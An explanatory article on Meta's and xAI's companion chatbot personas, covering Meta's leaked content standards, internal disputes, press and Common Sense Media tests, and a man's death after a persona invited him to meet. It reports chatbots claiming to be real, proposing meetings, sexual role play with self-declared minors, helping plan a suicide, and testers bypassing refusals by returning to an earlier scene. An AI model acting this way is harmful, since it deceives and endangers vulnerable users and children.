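# AI companion personas from Meta and xAI, and whether advertising shapes them

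## What are companion personas, and who offers them?

A companion persona is a chatbot with a name, a character and a manner of speaking, designed so that people relate to it as a friend, a partner or an entertainer. Specialist apps such as Replika and Character.AI offered them first. By the summer of 2025, two owners of social networks, Meta and xAI, also offered them. Meta, which runs Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp, had "AI characters", some made by the company and some by users. xAI, the artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk founded in 2023, had just added animated, speaking companions to the app for its chatbot Grok.

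Critics have long complained that social networks arrange their feeds to keep people there longer because that brings in more advertising money. Critics now worry that the same incentive applies to companion personas, in which people confide. Meta and xAI make a useful comparison because Meta earns nearly all its revenue from advertising, while xAI sold its companions mainly by subscription.

### How a persona is made

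Underneath every persona is a large language model, a program that has learned from great quantities of text to continue whatever text it receives. Such a model can write in almost any character. Companies settle on one mostly through the system prompt, a set of hidden instructions that the app places ahead of the user's first message. The model produces each reply as a continuation of everything that comes before it, prompt included, so a different prompt changes the manner of every answer. It takes very little text to do this. Here is an invented prompt for an ordinary assistant:

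> You are a helpful assistant. Answer accurately and briefly. If you don't know something, say so. Do not claim to have feelings or a personal life.

And here is one, also invented, for a girlfriend:

> You are Mara, 29, a baker who paints in the evenings. You are the user's girlfriend, and you are playful, affectionate and a little jealous. Use the user's name. Ask about their day and bring up things they told you before. Stay in character.

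If a user types that work went badly, the first prompt will likely produce a few suggestions for handling a difficult manager. The second is more likely to produce sympathy, a line about having missed the user all day, and a question about whether the boss from last week's story was to blame. The same model can give both replies without retraining. A company can also train a model further on dialogue in a character's style to make its manner more consistent, but the prompt alone has a large effect.

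In February 2026 Tesla began rolling out Grok, which has a choice of personalities, to cars in Britain. The Independent's *Grok AI gets a ‘sexy’ personality for UK Tesla owners* lists standard modes including Assistant, Language Tutor and Therapist, a Story Time mode for children, and adult modes with labels such as Romantic, Sexy and Argumentative. Drivers choose the voice separately, from a list that includes an upbeat woman and a calm man.

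Mara's question about last week's boss depends on memory, but the model by itself starts each conversation with no record of earlier ones. The app's software has to save earlier messages, or short notes about them, and insert the relevant ones into the text that the model receives. Other software can read the replies aloud or move an animated figure in time with them. The company also has to decide where in the app to put the persona, which mattered a good deal in the first of the big platforms' experiments.

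### From My AI to the Grok companions

Snap, which runs the messaging app Snapchat, launched a chatbot called My AI on 27 February 2023. It ran on a model from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, that Snap had customised. Snap's *Say Hi to My AI* (2023) suggested using it as an assistant, for help with gift ideas, a hiking trip or a recipe, though users could give it a name. Snap asked them not to share secrets with it or rely on it for advice. But My AI was a companion mostly because Snap pinned it to the top of the chat tab. *Snapchat is getting into the AI game with an OpenAI/GPT-powered chatbot* (Papachristou, 2023) reported that people could message it there as they would their friends. At first only subscribers paying $3.99 a month could use it, but in April Snap opened it to everyone. Snapchat reached 90% of Americans aged 13 to 24, according to Fortune (2023).

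In September 2023, Meta introduced a general assistant, Meta AI, and 28 characters with backstories, interests and opinions. Celebrities played some of them, and those characters had their own profiles on Instagram and Facebook. The characters listed in Meta's *Introducing New AI Experiences Across Our Family of Apps and Devices* (2023) lean towards hobbies and coaching, such as a sous chef, a golfer, and a sports debater with the face of the American football player Tom Brady. The list also includes the model Kendall Jenner as Billie, a "ride-or-die companion", and the YouTube star MrBeast as a teasing big brother. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told the launch audience that the project was about entertainment as well as answering queries, Digiday reported.

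By January 2026, Meta had withdrawn the celebrity characters modelled on Jenner, Brady and the rapper Snoop Dogg, according to HWSW's *Letiltja a Meta a tiniket az AI karakterekről*. Meta still treated its assistant and its characters separately. The Independent's *Meta pauses teen access to AI characters* reported that when Meta suspended teenagers' access to the characters that month, it let them keep the assistant.

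On 29 July 2024 Meta began letting users make their own characters with AI Studio, a tool it released first in the United States. Users chose a name, personality, tone, avatar and tagline, starting from a template or from scratch, and could make any character they liked within whatever limits Meta set and enforced. They could keep the character private, share it with followers and friends, or let anyone on Instagram, Messenger, WhatsApp or the web chat with it. Meta (2024) highlighted harmless examples, including a dog that offers affirmations and a talking stress ball. People with a following on Instagram could also set up an AI version of themselves to answer fans' messages, with the replies labelled as automatic. Meta stopped letting users create or edit characters on 10 August 2026, but existing characters and chats stayed active.

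xAI's turn came on 14 July 2025, when Musk announced on X, the social network that used to be Twitter, that paying Grok users could switch on "Companions" in their settings. The necessary subscription, SuperGrok, cost $30 a month, and Musk called the release a "soft launch", according to Gizmodo. There were two characters to begin with. Engadget's *Grok's AI chatbot now includes companions for you to 'romance'* (2025) described Ani as an anime-style woman for users to romance and Rudy (also spelled Rudi) as a foul-mannered red panda. Each had its own account on X. Meta had presented its characters as coaches, friends and entertainers. xAI put a romantic partner in its first release, and charged for her.

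### What a large platform adds

Meta and xAI can offer companion personas to people who already use their platforms, and they already have information about those people, whereas a standalone companion app has to find its own users and has no information about them when they arrive.

Meta and xAI already have an audience, and Meta's includes a great many teenagers. Companion apps have had teenage users too. In *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, a report for the American nonprofit Common Sense Media, Robb and Mann (2025) point out that Character.AI marketed itself to children as young as 13, and that apps nominally for adults relied on users to state their own age. Character.AI announced a ban on teenagers in the autumn of 2025. But teenagers had to go looking for Character.AI, while Instagram's characters were a tap away from their messages to classmates.

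A platform also has a social graph, its record of who knows, follows and messages whom. People who make a character can share it with their followers through those connections. On X, anyone can tag the general version of Grok under another person's post, and it often replies publicly. In *Grok in the Wild*, Mei, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) counted more than 7.1 million posts calling on Grok in the last seven days of August 2025. Few of these were about companionship. In a sample of 41,735 English-language exchanges from that August to November, about half were requests for information and another fifth were fact-checks. Grok replied to only about 62% of the posts that called on it, and half of its replies had 20 views or fewer after two days. Still, a company with a network can put its chatbot in front of people who have never opened a chatbot app, which a start-up can't easily do.

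Any companion app collects intimate conversations, and the legal terms can be sweeping. Robb and Mann quote Character.AI's terms as of June 2025, which gave the company a perpetual and irrevocable licence to commercialise what users wrote. A social network may also hold years of a user's posts, contacts and reactions before that user first messages a persona. Whether the persona draws on them depends on how the company builds it. Both Meta and xAI have used their users' words to develop their models. Meta said at the 2023 launch that conversations with its AIs would be a core part of improving them. That October, a Meta vice president wrote to Edward Markey, a US senator who had asked about young users, that the company had to "build models on data from teens, as well as adults". Markey (2025) quoted the line back to Zuckerberg two years later. Mei and colleagues note that xAI gave Grok data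 from X both in training and when answering.

The last difference is that a large platform already has an advertising business, with the sales staff, measurement tools and habits that go with it. Meta and xAI differ less in this respect than they first appear to, because xAI owns X, a social network funded by advertising. According to *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that Musk's rocket company SpaceX filed before selling shares to the public, xAI acquired X on 28 March 2025 and SpaceX acquired xAI on 2 February 2026. xAI had therefore owned X for more than three months when Ani appeared. The prospectus's glossary describes X as a "distribution and data engine" for SpaceX's AI products. Musk controlled all three companies before these deals, and SpaceX estimated that he would hold about 82% of its votes after the share sale.

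### How many people use them

SpaceX counted about 550 million monthly users of X and Grok together at the end of March 2026. Of these, 117 million had used Grok's AI features, up from 89 million three months earlier. That figure includes people who used Grok for any purpose, and the share who talk to Ani is unknown. *Grok Is Gaining on ChatGPT and Gemini* (Kantrowitz, 2026) cites figures from the analytics firm Apptopia showing that 82% of the Grok app's weekly users over the six months to February 2026 were male. ChatGPT's users were split almost evenly between men and women. Kantrowitz thinks xAI built the anime companion to attract Grok's mostly male audience.

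For companions in general, the number that politicians and journalists cite most often comes from Robb and Mann, who found that 72% of American teenagers had used an AI companion at least once. Their survey, which the research organisation NORC carried out in April and May 2025, had a nationally representative sample of 1,060 people aged 13 to 17. Some 52% were regular users, meaning a few times a month or more, and 13% used companions every day. (Markey's letter gives the 52% as a share of those who had tried companions. It is a share of all the teenagers, which makes regular use more common than the letter implies.)

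The answers depend heavily on what respondents took a companion to be. The questionnaire described companions as "like digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want", designed for conversations that feel personal and meaningful, and named Character.AI and Replika as examples. It also counted general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude if a teenager used them as companions, but excluded homework helpers, image generators and voice assistants that only answer questions. This definition is reasonable, but wide enough that someone who once asked ChatGPT for a different view of a quarrel could fairly have answered yes.

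The answers on how teenagers used companions suggest that many had something fairly casual in mind:

| Use or view of AI companions | Share of all teenagers |
| --- | --- |
| As a tool or program | 46% |
| Conversation or social practice | 18% |
| Emotional or mental health support | 12% |
| Role-play or imaginative scenarios | 12% |
| As a friend or best friend | 9% |
| Romantic or flirtatious interactions | 8% |

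The teenagers surveyed could choose more than one answer, and 33% chose at least one of the five social uses below the first row. That figure is probably a better guide than the 72% to teenagers' use of the kind of personas that Meta and xAI offer.

In *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), its press release for the survey, Common Sense Media said it was backing legislation to ban companions for minors. But Robb and Mann also report many findings that weaken the case for a ban, such as that 80% of companion users spent more time with real friends than with chatbots.

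The survey can't show how many of these teenagers were talking to Meta's characters, which the questionnaire didn't include among its examples. xAI didn't release Ani and Rudi until about two months after the last interviews.

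## What did Meta's internal rules allow?

Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids*, by Jeff Horwitz (14 August 2025), described an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". In the document, Meta set out which chatbot outputs its staff and contractors should treat as acceptable, including romantic conversation with children. A second article that day reported on a cognitively impaired man who died after setting out to meet a Meta persona. Both articles appear in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, a collection of the reporting on Meta that won a prize in 2026.

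The document ran to more than 200 pages and covered the Meta AI assistant and the chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it. It also included the caveat that acceptable outputs were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". Meta confirmed that the document was genuine.

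### From a rule book to a model's behaviour

Content standards usually reach a model indirectly, through people who judge its replies, whereas a system prompt goes straight into the text that the model continues. In *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots* (Hendrix, 2025), a podcast from the nonprofit Tech Policy Press, Horwitz said that Meta's staff and contract workers used the document to decide whether a reply to a given prompt was acceptable. An entry could contain a sample prompt, a reply that would pass and the reason it passed. Some entries also showed where a reply would fail. For instance, if a user asked for a picture of someone hurting an old man, workers were to pass images of punching and kicking but fail any that showed death or gore.

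In the usual method, a worker sees a prompt with one or more of the model's replies, and either marks each reply as acceptable or picks the better of two. Engineers can then use these judgments in several ways:

- They retrain the chatbot on replies that passed, so that it produces more like them.
- They train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how a worker would judge any reply, and then adjust the chatbot so that its replies score well.
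- They build filters that block replies resembling the ones that failed.
- They run a fixed set of prompts through each new version and count the failures.

Horwitz's articles don't cover which of these methods Meta used. With any of them, a few thousand human judgments affect millions of conversations that no worker has seen, because the software generalises from the examples.

Suppose a 14-year-old writes that the chatbot is the only one who understands them. The model might kindly suggest that they talk to a friend, or it might reply that it has fallen in love with them too. A worker following Meta's standards would have had no ground for failing the second reply, so a reward model trained on such ratings wouldn't penalize it either. If the persona's system prompt called for an affectionate girlfriend, that would probably make the declaration of love more likely, and the ratings would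 not counteract this.

Horwitz explained to Hendrix that "acceptable" meant Meta would leave the model alone, even if the reply was a little unfortunate. It was not an order to flirt with children, so the caveat about ideal outputs is accurate. But the caveat offers little comfort, because a chatbot's manner comes from its training text, its prompt and whatever its makers reward, and Meta used the standards to define when it would not interfere with the result.

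### Where the lines lay

Most of the outcry was over the sentence "It is acceptable to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual." *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children* (Jackson, 2025) reports that it came from a section on chats with users who describe themselves as children. The sample replies Horwitz published for romantic role play with a minor included physical intimacy.

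Meta's rules barred a chatbot from describing sexual actions to a child during role play, and from describing a child under 13 in terms suggesting that the child was sexually desirable. A chatbot could, however, praise a child's looks in terms that conveyed attractiveness, and one of the examples marked acceptable was a reply to a user who claimed to be eight. A contractor would have had to distinguish attractiveness from desirability with only a few sample replies as a guide. The passages that Horwitz quoted contain no equivalent rule about desirability for users aged 13 to 17, which left the ban on describing sexual actions as the main limit for that group.

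The age of 13 is also the minimum for using Meta's chatbots. Senator Markey noted in his 2025 letter to Zuckerberg that the company officially kept younger children off its platforms, yet its rules repeatedly included examples of them talking to its AI. Such examples have an innocent use, since children lie about their age and a chatbot needs some way to respond when one admits it, but one would then expect the approved reply to end the conversation or alert someone. Markey asked whether Meta's chatbots did either. In the example with the eight-year-old, the chatbot continued the conversation with compliments.

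The document's other rules were an odd mix of strict and lax. Meta barred hate speech but allowed statements that demean people on the basis of protected characteristics such as race. A chatbot could write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people, though as Jackson noted, it could not "dehumanize" them by likening them to animals. It could produce a false story about a living member of the British royal family if it added that the story was untrue. It could not give definitive medical advice with words like "I recommend", but it could tell someone that doctors typically treat advanced colon cancer with healing crystals. According to the document, this was allowed because Meta had no policy requiring information to be accurate.

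Horwitz also found no rules against a chatbot telling users it was a real person or proposing to meet them.

### Hosting speech and producing it

Evelyn Douek of Stanford Law School, who studies how technology companies regulate speech, told Horwitz she was puzzled that Meta would let its bots generate some of this material, such as the passage on race and intelligence. Social media companies have long defended leaving offensive posts up, usually by arguing that someone else wrote them. Douek distinguished between a platform allowing a user to post troubling material and the platform producing it. She thinks the law on the second is unsettled, but "morally, ethically and technically, it's clearly a different question".

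One unsettled question is whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's replies. This US federal law has long shielded platforms from liability for what their users post, and a chatbot's reply is not obviously a user's post. The question is harder for Meta's characters because users create most of them. Someone who designs a flirtatious persona has some responsibility for how it behaves, but Meta's model writes each reply, and Meta decides which replies its contractors should mark down.

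Hendrix raised a counter-argument that some civil society groups have made in the Character.AI litigation. They argue that a chatbot's output can reflect the expressive choices of the people who create and use it, and that users may have a right to receive it. If courts accept this, it will limit what governments can punish, but it won't oblige Meta to offer romance to a 13-year-old.

Meta seems to have recognised that its own output needed separate rules from its users' posts. Horwitz thought a user could probably post a sexualised picture of the singer Taylor Swift on Meta's platforms, but the standards required Meta AI to refuse a request for one. On conversations with children, he thought the rules were looser for the chatbot than for users. He had no doubt that Meta would forbid an adult user to speak to a child in the way the standards allowed a chatbot to.

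### Was it a mistake?

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the passages about children "were and are erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that the company had removed them. He said Meta should never have allowed such conversations with children, and acknowledged that it had enforced its ban on them inconsistently. He said its policies on AI characters were clear and prohibited content that sexualises children and sexualised role play between adults and minors. In *Meta’s AI policies let chatbots get romantic with minors*, he told the technology site The Verge that these policies were separate from the hundreds of "examples, notes, and annotations" that teams had produced as they grappled with the subject.

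Meta removed the passages that let chatbots flirt or engage in romantic role play with children. It did not change the provisions on false information or on romantic role play with adults, and Stone said that other passages Reuters had asked about were also unchanged. The company had no comment on the race example and declined to share the updated document.

In effect, Stone says that somebody wrote bad examples into a sound policy. That could happen in a 200-page document. The lawyers and executives who approved it may not have read every sample reply, or someone could have added the passages after they approved it. Horwitz's articles don't date the approvals or the passages. As Horwitz summarised it for Hendrix, Meta's position was that its senior policy people had never really intended to authorise this.

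But the wording is hard to explain as a stray annotation. The sentence about romantic or sensual conversation is a general rule that doesn't depend on the examples beneath it. The stated reason for the compliments to the eight-year-old was another general rule. Whoever set different limits for children under 13 must also have thought about the subject. Horwitz called the standards an operational document that Meta was using to train its model. And Meta left the passages in place until Reuters asked about them in August, although the Wall Street Journal had reported in April that Meta's chatbots engaged in sexual role play with users of all ages.

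Stone admitted that enforcement was inconsistent. Some of that inconsistency must have come from the instructions, because contractors could hardly have enforced a ban on romance with minors while using a rule book that allowed it.

As Stone described it, Meta's policy prohibited *sexualised* content and role play, but he didn't use the word "romantic". A chatbot that tells a 15-year-old it loves them might therefore comply with both that policy and the content standards. The sample replies with physical intimacy and the compliments to an eight-year-old are much harder to reconcile with the policy. So Stone was probably right that parts of the document contradicted Meta's policy, but the permission for romance may not have been one of them.

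The listed approvals are good evidence that the document went through Meta's formal process and that the departments that should have caught such a passage took part, but they don't show whether any particular executive read it. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (2025), Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, demanded every draft and final version and said he intended to learn who had approved the policies and how long they had applied. Senator Markey asked how examples got into the document and who had to approve them. Meta missed Hawley's first deadline, citing a technical issue, and later began to supply documents, according to Fox News' *Leaked Meta documents show how AI chatbots handle child exploitation*.

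Meta changed its explanation slightly in the weeks after the report. The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens* (2025) reported that another spokesperson, Stephanie Otway, admitted the earlier guidelines had been inadequate and called the company's new restrictions for teenagers "interim changes". Inadequate guidelines are a more plausible description of what Horwitz found than an erroneous note.

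Business Insider then obtained the revised guidelines that contractors were using. Engadget's *Meta has introduced revised guardrails for its AI chatbots* reported that they now barred romantic role play if the user was a minor or asked the AI to play one. They also barred advice to minors about romantic or intimate physical contact. Chatbots could still discuss child abuse as a subject and explain in general terms how grooming works. Fox News paraphrased Stone as telling Business Insider that the guidelines reflected Meta's policy against "sexualized or romantic" role play involving minors.

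### The argument inside Meta

A lawsuit produced better evidence of what Meta's leaders had wanted. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued the company in 2023 over addictive feeds and its failure to protect children from predators, and in March 2026 a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million, Fortune (2026) reported. In November 2025 Torrez won a ruling that brought Meta's chatbot records into the case, according to Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025). Meta had objected that producing them was "entirely infeasible" with two months left for gathering evidence.

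A filing that quoted internal emails and messages became public on 26 January 2026, and Horwitz reported on it in Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026). Most of the messages he described date from the first three months of 2024, before Meta released AI Studio that July. Staff were arguing about whether adults should be able to create romantic personas that were under 18 and, separately, whether users under 18 should have access to romantic personas.

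In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that he did not think a product offering adults underage romantic AIs was "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, Meta's global head of safety, agreed that they should push to block it because "it sexualizes minors". They appear to have succeeded. In a February message, an employee whose name is redacted in the filing reported Zuckerberg's view that adults should not be able to interact with under-18 AIs for romance.

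According to Reuters' paraphrase of the same message, Zuckerberg wanted to block "explicit" sexual conversations for "at least younger teens". This leaves it unclear whether the block would cover older teenagers, and it doesn't mention romance short of explicit sex. According to a summary of a meeting on 20 February, Zuckerberg wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to present its approach in terms of choice and "non-censorship". The only specific relaxation Reuters quoted from the summary was for adults, who would be allowed "racier" conversations about sex.

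By March, the argument had moved on to parental controls. One employee wrote to another that "we" had pushed hard to let parents turn the chatbots off, but that the leaders of the generative AI group had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg. According to the same exchange, staff were working on "Romance AI chatbots" that Meta would allow for users under 18.

Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister who ran Meta's global policy until early 2025, also objected. In an email that Reuters did not date, he called the company's approach to sexualised companions unwise and feared that sexual interaction might become teenagers' main use for them. "Is that really what we want these products to be known for", he asked, adding that a public backlash was inevitable. The email shows that Meta's leaders were discussing how teenagers were likely to use the companions well before Horwitz obtained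 the standards.

The state concluded from these documents that "Meta, driven by Zuckerberg", had rejected its safety staff's recommendations and declined to impose reasonable guardrails. Stone called this cherry-picking. He said even the documents the state selected showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit AIs should not be available to younger users and that adults should not be able to create underage AIs for romance.

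Stone's account is more convincing on the second of those points, because Zuckerberg reportedly took the same side as Sinha and Davis, which the state's summary does not allow for. The state's case is much stronger on parental controls. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* fits the messages better than either side's summary because it reports both that Zuckerberg opposed explicit conversations with minors and that he rejected the controls.

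All of this evidence is second-hand. The documents that the state cited include nothing written by Zuckerberg. The employee who described the decision on parental controls seems to have heard of it from the generative AI group's leaders, who had a reason to invoke their boss and could have exaggerated his view to end an argument. Meta has the same problem, because the February message Stone relied on is also an employee's account of what Zuckerberg thought. If that message is good evidence of a direction to protect teenagers, the March exchange deserves some weight too.

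The messages do show that senior safety staff objected in writing, and that at least two employees understood romantic chatbots for under-18s to be in development in March 2024. Meta says the permission in the content standards was an error. But the standards allowed "romantic or sensual" conversation with a child while forbidding descriptions of sexual acts, which is roughly what a company would write for a product that offered teenagers romance without explicit sex. The permission looks more like a result of that plan than an error, though none of the messages Reuters quoted mentions the standards.

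## How have Meta's chatbots behaved in use?

The Wall Street Journal began testing Meta's chatbots in January 2025, seven months before Reuters published the content standards. Its reporters found that the chatbots did most of what the standards allowed with minors and some of what the standards prohibited. Other journalists and Common Sense Media have run tests since then. Meta called the first tests contrived and a later round out of date, and it blamed some failures on poor enforcement. It defends its newest chatbot, Muse, on different grounds, because Muse is for adults and Meta has chosen to let it talk about sex.

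### The Wall Street Journal's tests

For The Wall Street Journal's *Meta’s ‘Digital Companions’ Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025), reporters held hundreds of test conversations over several months with Meta AI and with characters that users had made. In some, they used Instagram accounts registered to 13-year-olds, and in others they stated an age.

Both kinds of chatbot took part in sexual role play and sometimes escalated it. On the 13-year-olds' accounts, Meta AI continued even when the tester began by giving an age and school grade. It routinely worked the user's age into the story, for example by planning how to keep the parents from finding out. Meta had paid celebrities, including the actors Kristen Bell and Judi Dench and the wrestler John Cena, for the use of their voices. People familiar with the deals told the Journal that Meta had promised to keep those voices out of explicit conversations.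 Speaking as Cena, Meta AI moved into a graphic scene with a user who claimed to be a 14-year-old girl.

In another chat, the tester asked what would happen if a police officer walked in after Cena had sex with a 17-year-old fan. The chatbot described Cena's arrest for statutory rape and the end of his career. The Journal interpreted this as awareness that the behaviour was wrong and illegal. It shows at least that the model could write accurately about the law while depicting the crime, so missing information didn't explain its failure to stop. Meta's training had not made the user's age a reliable reason to stop.

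Meta AI often refused, or tried to steer young users towards something like building a snowman. But testers could regularly get past this by asking it to go back to the previous scene.

A Meta spokesman called the use "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical", and spoke of people who spend hours manipulating the company's products. That is a fair description of the police scene, which few real users would think to ask for, but not of a user who gives their age at the start and asks to return to an earlier scene. Meta's staff had found similar behavior. One employee wrote in an internal note that the AI would break its rules "within a few prompts", even after a user said they were 13.

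The Journal also looked at user-made characters that Meta had approved and was recommending as "popular". The vast majority would take part in sexual scenarios with adults. One presented itself as a 12-year-old boy and promised not to tell its parents about dating a man. In February the Journal sent Meta transcripts of chats with another, a sexualised schoolgirl, and the character was still available two months later.

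After it saw the findings, Meta made a separate version of Meta AI for accounts registered to teenagers, which refused to go beyond kissing, and sharply limited explicit audio in the celebrities' voices. But in the last days before publication, Meta AI still often allowed sexual role play with users who said they were underage. The most likely explanation is that Meta assigned the new version based on the age in the account's registration, not on what the user typed. If so, a 14-year-old who had signed up with a false date of birth would have got the adult version, and telling the chatbot their real age might have made no difference.

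### The death of Thongbue Wongbandue

Four weeks before the Journal's article, Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old from Piscataway, New Jersey, died on his way to meet one of Meta's personas. The public did not learn of his death until August. A stroke in 2017 had ended his career as a chef. By early 2025 he was having bouts of confusion and had got lost in his own neighbourhood. His wife, Linda, had booked him a dementia screening. Outside the family, he socialised mainly on Facebook. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025) reconstructs what happened from the family's account and the transcript of the chats, which is only about a thousand words long.

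The persona, "Big sis Billie", was one of Meta's own characters, not one of the thousands that users had made. Meta deleted Kendall Jenner's Billie and the other celebrity characters less than a year after their launch, but kept a variant of Billie on Messenger. The variant had a picture of a different dark-haired woman and the same opening line, which introduces Billie as the user's older sister and confidante.

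Wongbandue's first message was the letter "T", apparently a slip. His daughter, Julie, said every message the chatbot sent after that was flirtatious. He called it his sister and said it should visit him in the United States. It asked whether he meant a sisterly sleepover or was hinting at something more. In often garbled messages, he told it he had had a stroke, was confused, and liked it. Horwitz notes that he never said he wanted romantic role play.

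When Wongbandue wrote that he wouldn't die before they met, the chatbot said its feelings for him went beyond a sister's. He tried to slow things down by suggesting that they meet first, and it offered to travel to New Jersey that weekend. He said he could come to it instead. It told him that it was a 20-minute drive away and could leave the door unlocked. He asked several times whether it was real, and it answered, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" When he asked where it lived, it gave him 123 Main Street in New York, with an apartment number and a door code, and asked whether to expect a kiss.

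On 25 March his family spent the day trying to stop him from going. Linda hid his phone, Julie argued with him, and his son called the police, who said they couldn't hold him but got him to carry a tracking device. At 8.45 that evening he set off for the station at a jog, pulling a suitcase. About half an hour later he fell near a university car park, injuring his head and neck. He died on 28 March after three days on life support.

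Meta warned at the top of the conversation that AI generated the messages and that some might be inaccurate or inappropriate, but the chatbot's first few texts pushed the warning off the screen. The letters "AI" stayed visible in small type under Billie's name, but they would have helped only someone who knew what they meant. When Julie found the messages and told her mother, Linda, that Billie was an AI, Linda replied, "It's a what?" Next to the profile picture was a blue tick, which Meta uses to signal that a profile is authentic. The profile really was Meta's, but a confused man could easily have taken the tick to mean that Billie was a real woman.

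Wongbandue had doubts and sensibly asked the chatbot whether it was real. A label is of little use if the chatbot contradicts it when asked directly. Julie thought he would probably have been deterred if it hadn't told him it was real.

Wongbandue was the first to mention a visit. The chatbot made the visit romantic, kept returning to it and gave him an address, 123 Main Street, which Americans use as a placeholder on sample forms. One would expect a language model to do this when continuing a conversation between an affectionate young woman and a man who wants to see her, since in most such stories an invitation comes next. Meta could have trained the model not to do this, but its content standards had no rule against it.

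Meta declined to comment on the death or on why it let chatbots tell users they were real people. It said only that Big sis Billie was not Kendall Jenner and did not claim to be her.

Four months after the death, a Reuters reporter tried Billie and other Meta personas. They moved from small talk to questions about the user's love life and routinely proposed themselves as partners unless the user firmly turned them down. They often suggested meeting, unprompted, and assured the user they were real. Billie proposed a date at a real rooftop bar in Manhattan.

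### Imitations of celebrities

Later in August 2025, Horwitz reported in Reuters' *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission* on dozens of characters that imitated living people on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, including Swift and the actors Scarlett Johansson and Anne Hathaway. In several weeks of testing, the characters often insisted they were the real stars, routinely made sexual advances and often invited the tester to meet them. When the tester asked for intimate pictures, characters based on adults produced lifelike images of those stars in lingerie or in the bath. A character based on a 16-year-old film actor produced a shirtless picture of him.

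Users had made many of these with Meta's tools, but a product leader in Meta's generative AI division had made at least three, including two of Swift. The same employee had made other characters with sexual themes, one of which cast the user as an 18-year-old sold into slavery in ancient Rome. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the employee had created them for product testing, but the characters were open to the public, and their counters showed more than 10 million interactions with users.

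Stone said that Meta's tools should not have made intimate images of the adults or any pictures of child celebrities, and he blamed the lingerie pictures on failures to enforce company policy. His explanation is believable, since the content standards required Meta AI to refuse a request for a sexualised picture of Swift. Reuters also found that xAI's Grok would produce images of celebrities in their underwear. Meta's rules prohibit "direct impersonation", but Stone said the characters themselves were acceptable if Meta had labelled them as parodies. Some had no such label. Meta deleted about a dozen characters shortly before the article came out, some labelled and some not.

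A parody label seems a weak safeguard when a chatbot insists it is the real person. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, head of the American performers' union SAG-AFTRA, was worried about the stars' safety. Some already have stalkers, and a chatbot that claims to be the star and invites people to visit could encourage them.

### Common Sense Media's tests with teenage accounts

On 28 August 2025, Common Sense Media (2025) published the results of tests in which adults used Meta's chatbots through accounts set to teenage ages. The tests covered sex, self-harm, eating disorders, drugs, hate speech and dangerous stunts. Common Sense Media recommended that nobody under 18 use Meta AI.

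The worst failures concerned self-harm. When testers told Meta AI outright that they were hurting themselves, in some cases it offered no crisis line or other help. *Incident 1200* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, records that Stanford clinicians took part in the testing and that in one chat the bot joined in planning a suicide. According to the full assessment, Common Sense Media's *Meta AI*, the assistant also helped plan an extreme diet, and a companion gave further weight-loss advice to a user who had reported a dangerously low weight. The filters also blocked some harmless questions about friendship and growing up.

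The characters claimed to be real here too. One told a tester that it had seen her in the school hallway and thought she was pretty. Others described their families and schools. Some brought up drugs themselves, and one invited the user over to smoke while the parents were out. According to the Journal, Zuckerberg approved a ban in late 2024 on users registered as teenagers using user-made characters. But according to the assessment, teenagers could use both user-made characters and Meta's own, such as Billie, the following summer.

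Common Sense Media also printed the notes that Meta AI's memory had saved from one test account. It argued that the memory had become fixated on the girl's eating disorder and left out that she loved her sister and liked history. By a rough count, half of the 27 notes concern weight or eating. The rest cover details such as her hair colour and shyness, and one records that her friends think she talks to the chatbot too much. The tester had steered the conversation through a list of sensitive subjects, so many notes about weight or eating were to be expected. They could still do harm, since the assessment found that the chatbot repeatedly returned to the girl's weight.

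On sexual role play, the assessment found Meta AI "much better" at catching sexual content on teenage accounts than it was before Meta's fixes, though it still let some through. It also missed situations that involved no explicit words, such as a user's description of a teacher grooming a pupil. A filter that looks for particular words would fail in the same way.

When testers asked Meta AI for advice on things like deodorant, it often named particular brands. Common Sense Media said it had no evidence that Meta was pushing products on purpose. A model trained on the web will name well-known brands anyway, so these answers are weak evidence of a commercial motive.

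The day after the results came out, Meta said it would train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide, disordered eating or potentially inappropriate romance with teenagers (Zeff, 2025, *Meta updates chatbot rules to avoid inappropriate topics with teen users*). Common Sense Media tested Meta AI again that autumn, this time alongside ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It reported on 20 November that the chatbots had improved on explicit talk of suicide and self-harm, but that all four consistently failed to recognise other signs of mental illness (Common Sense Media, 2025). Meta told Education Week (2025) that the tests predated important safety updates. Even if that is right, the November results make Meta look less exceptional on mental health than the August results did, because its rivals' general assistants had similar trouble. Unlike those assistants, Meta's chatbot had told teenagers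 that it had seen them in the hallway.

### Muse, an agent for adults

Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026. Muse is an agent: it can talk with its user and carry out tasks for them, such as managing email and a calendar. Each user's Muse runs on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer on Meta's servers. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes a separate system, Sentinel, which controls whether Muse may act on the internet or in a connected service, or must ask the user first. The app had more than 10 million downloads by November.

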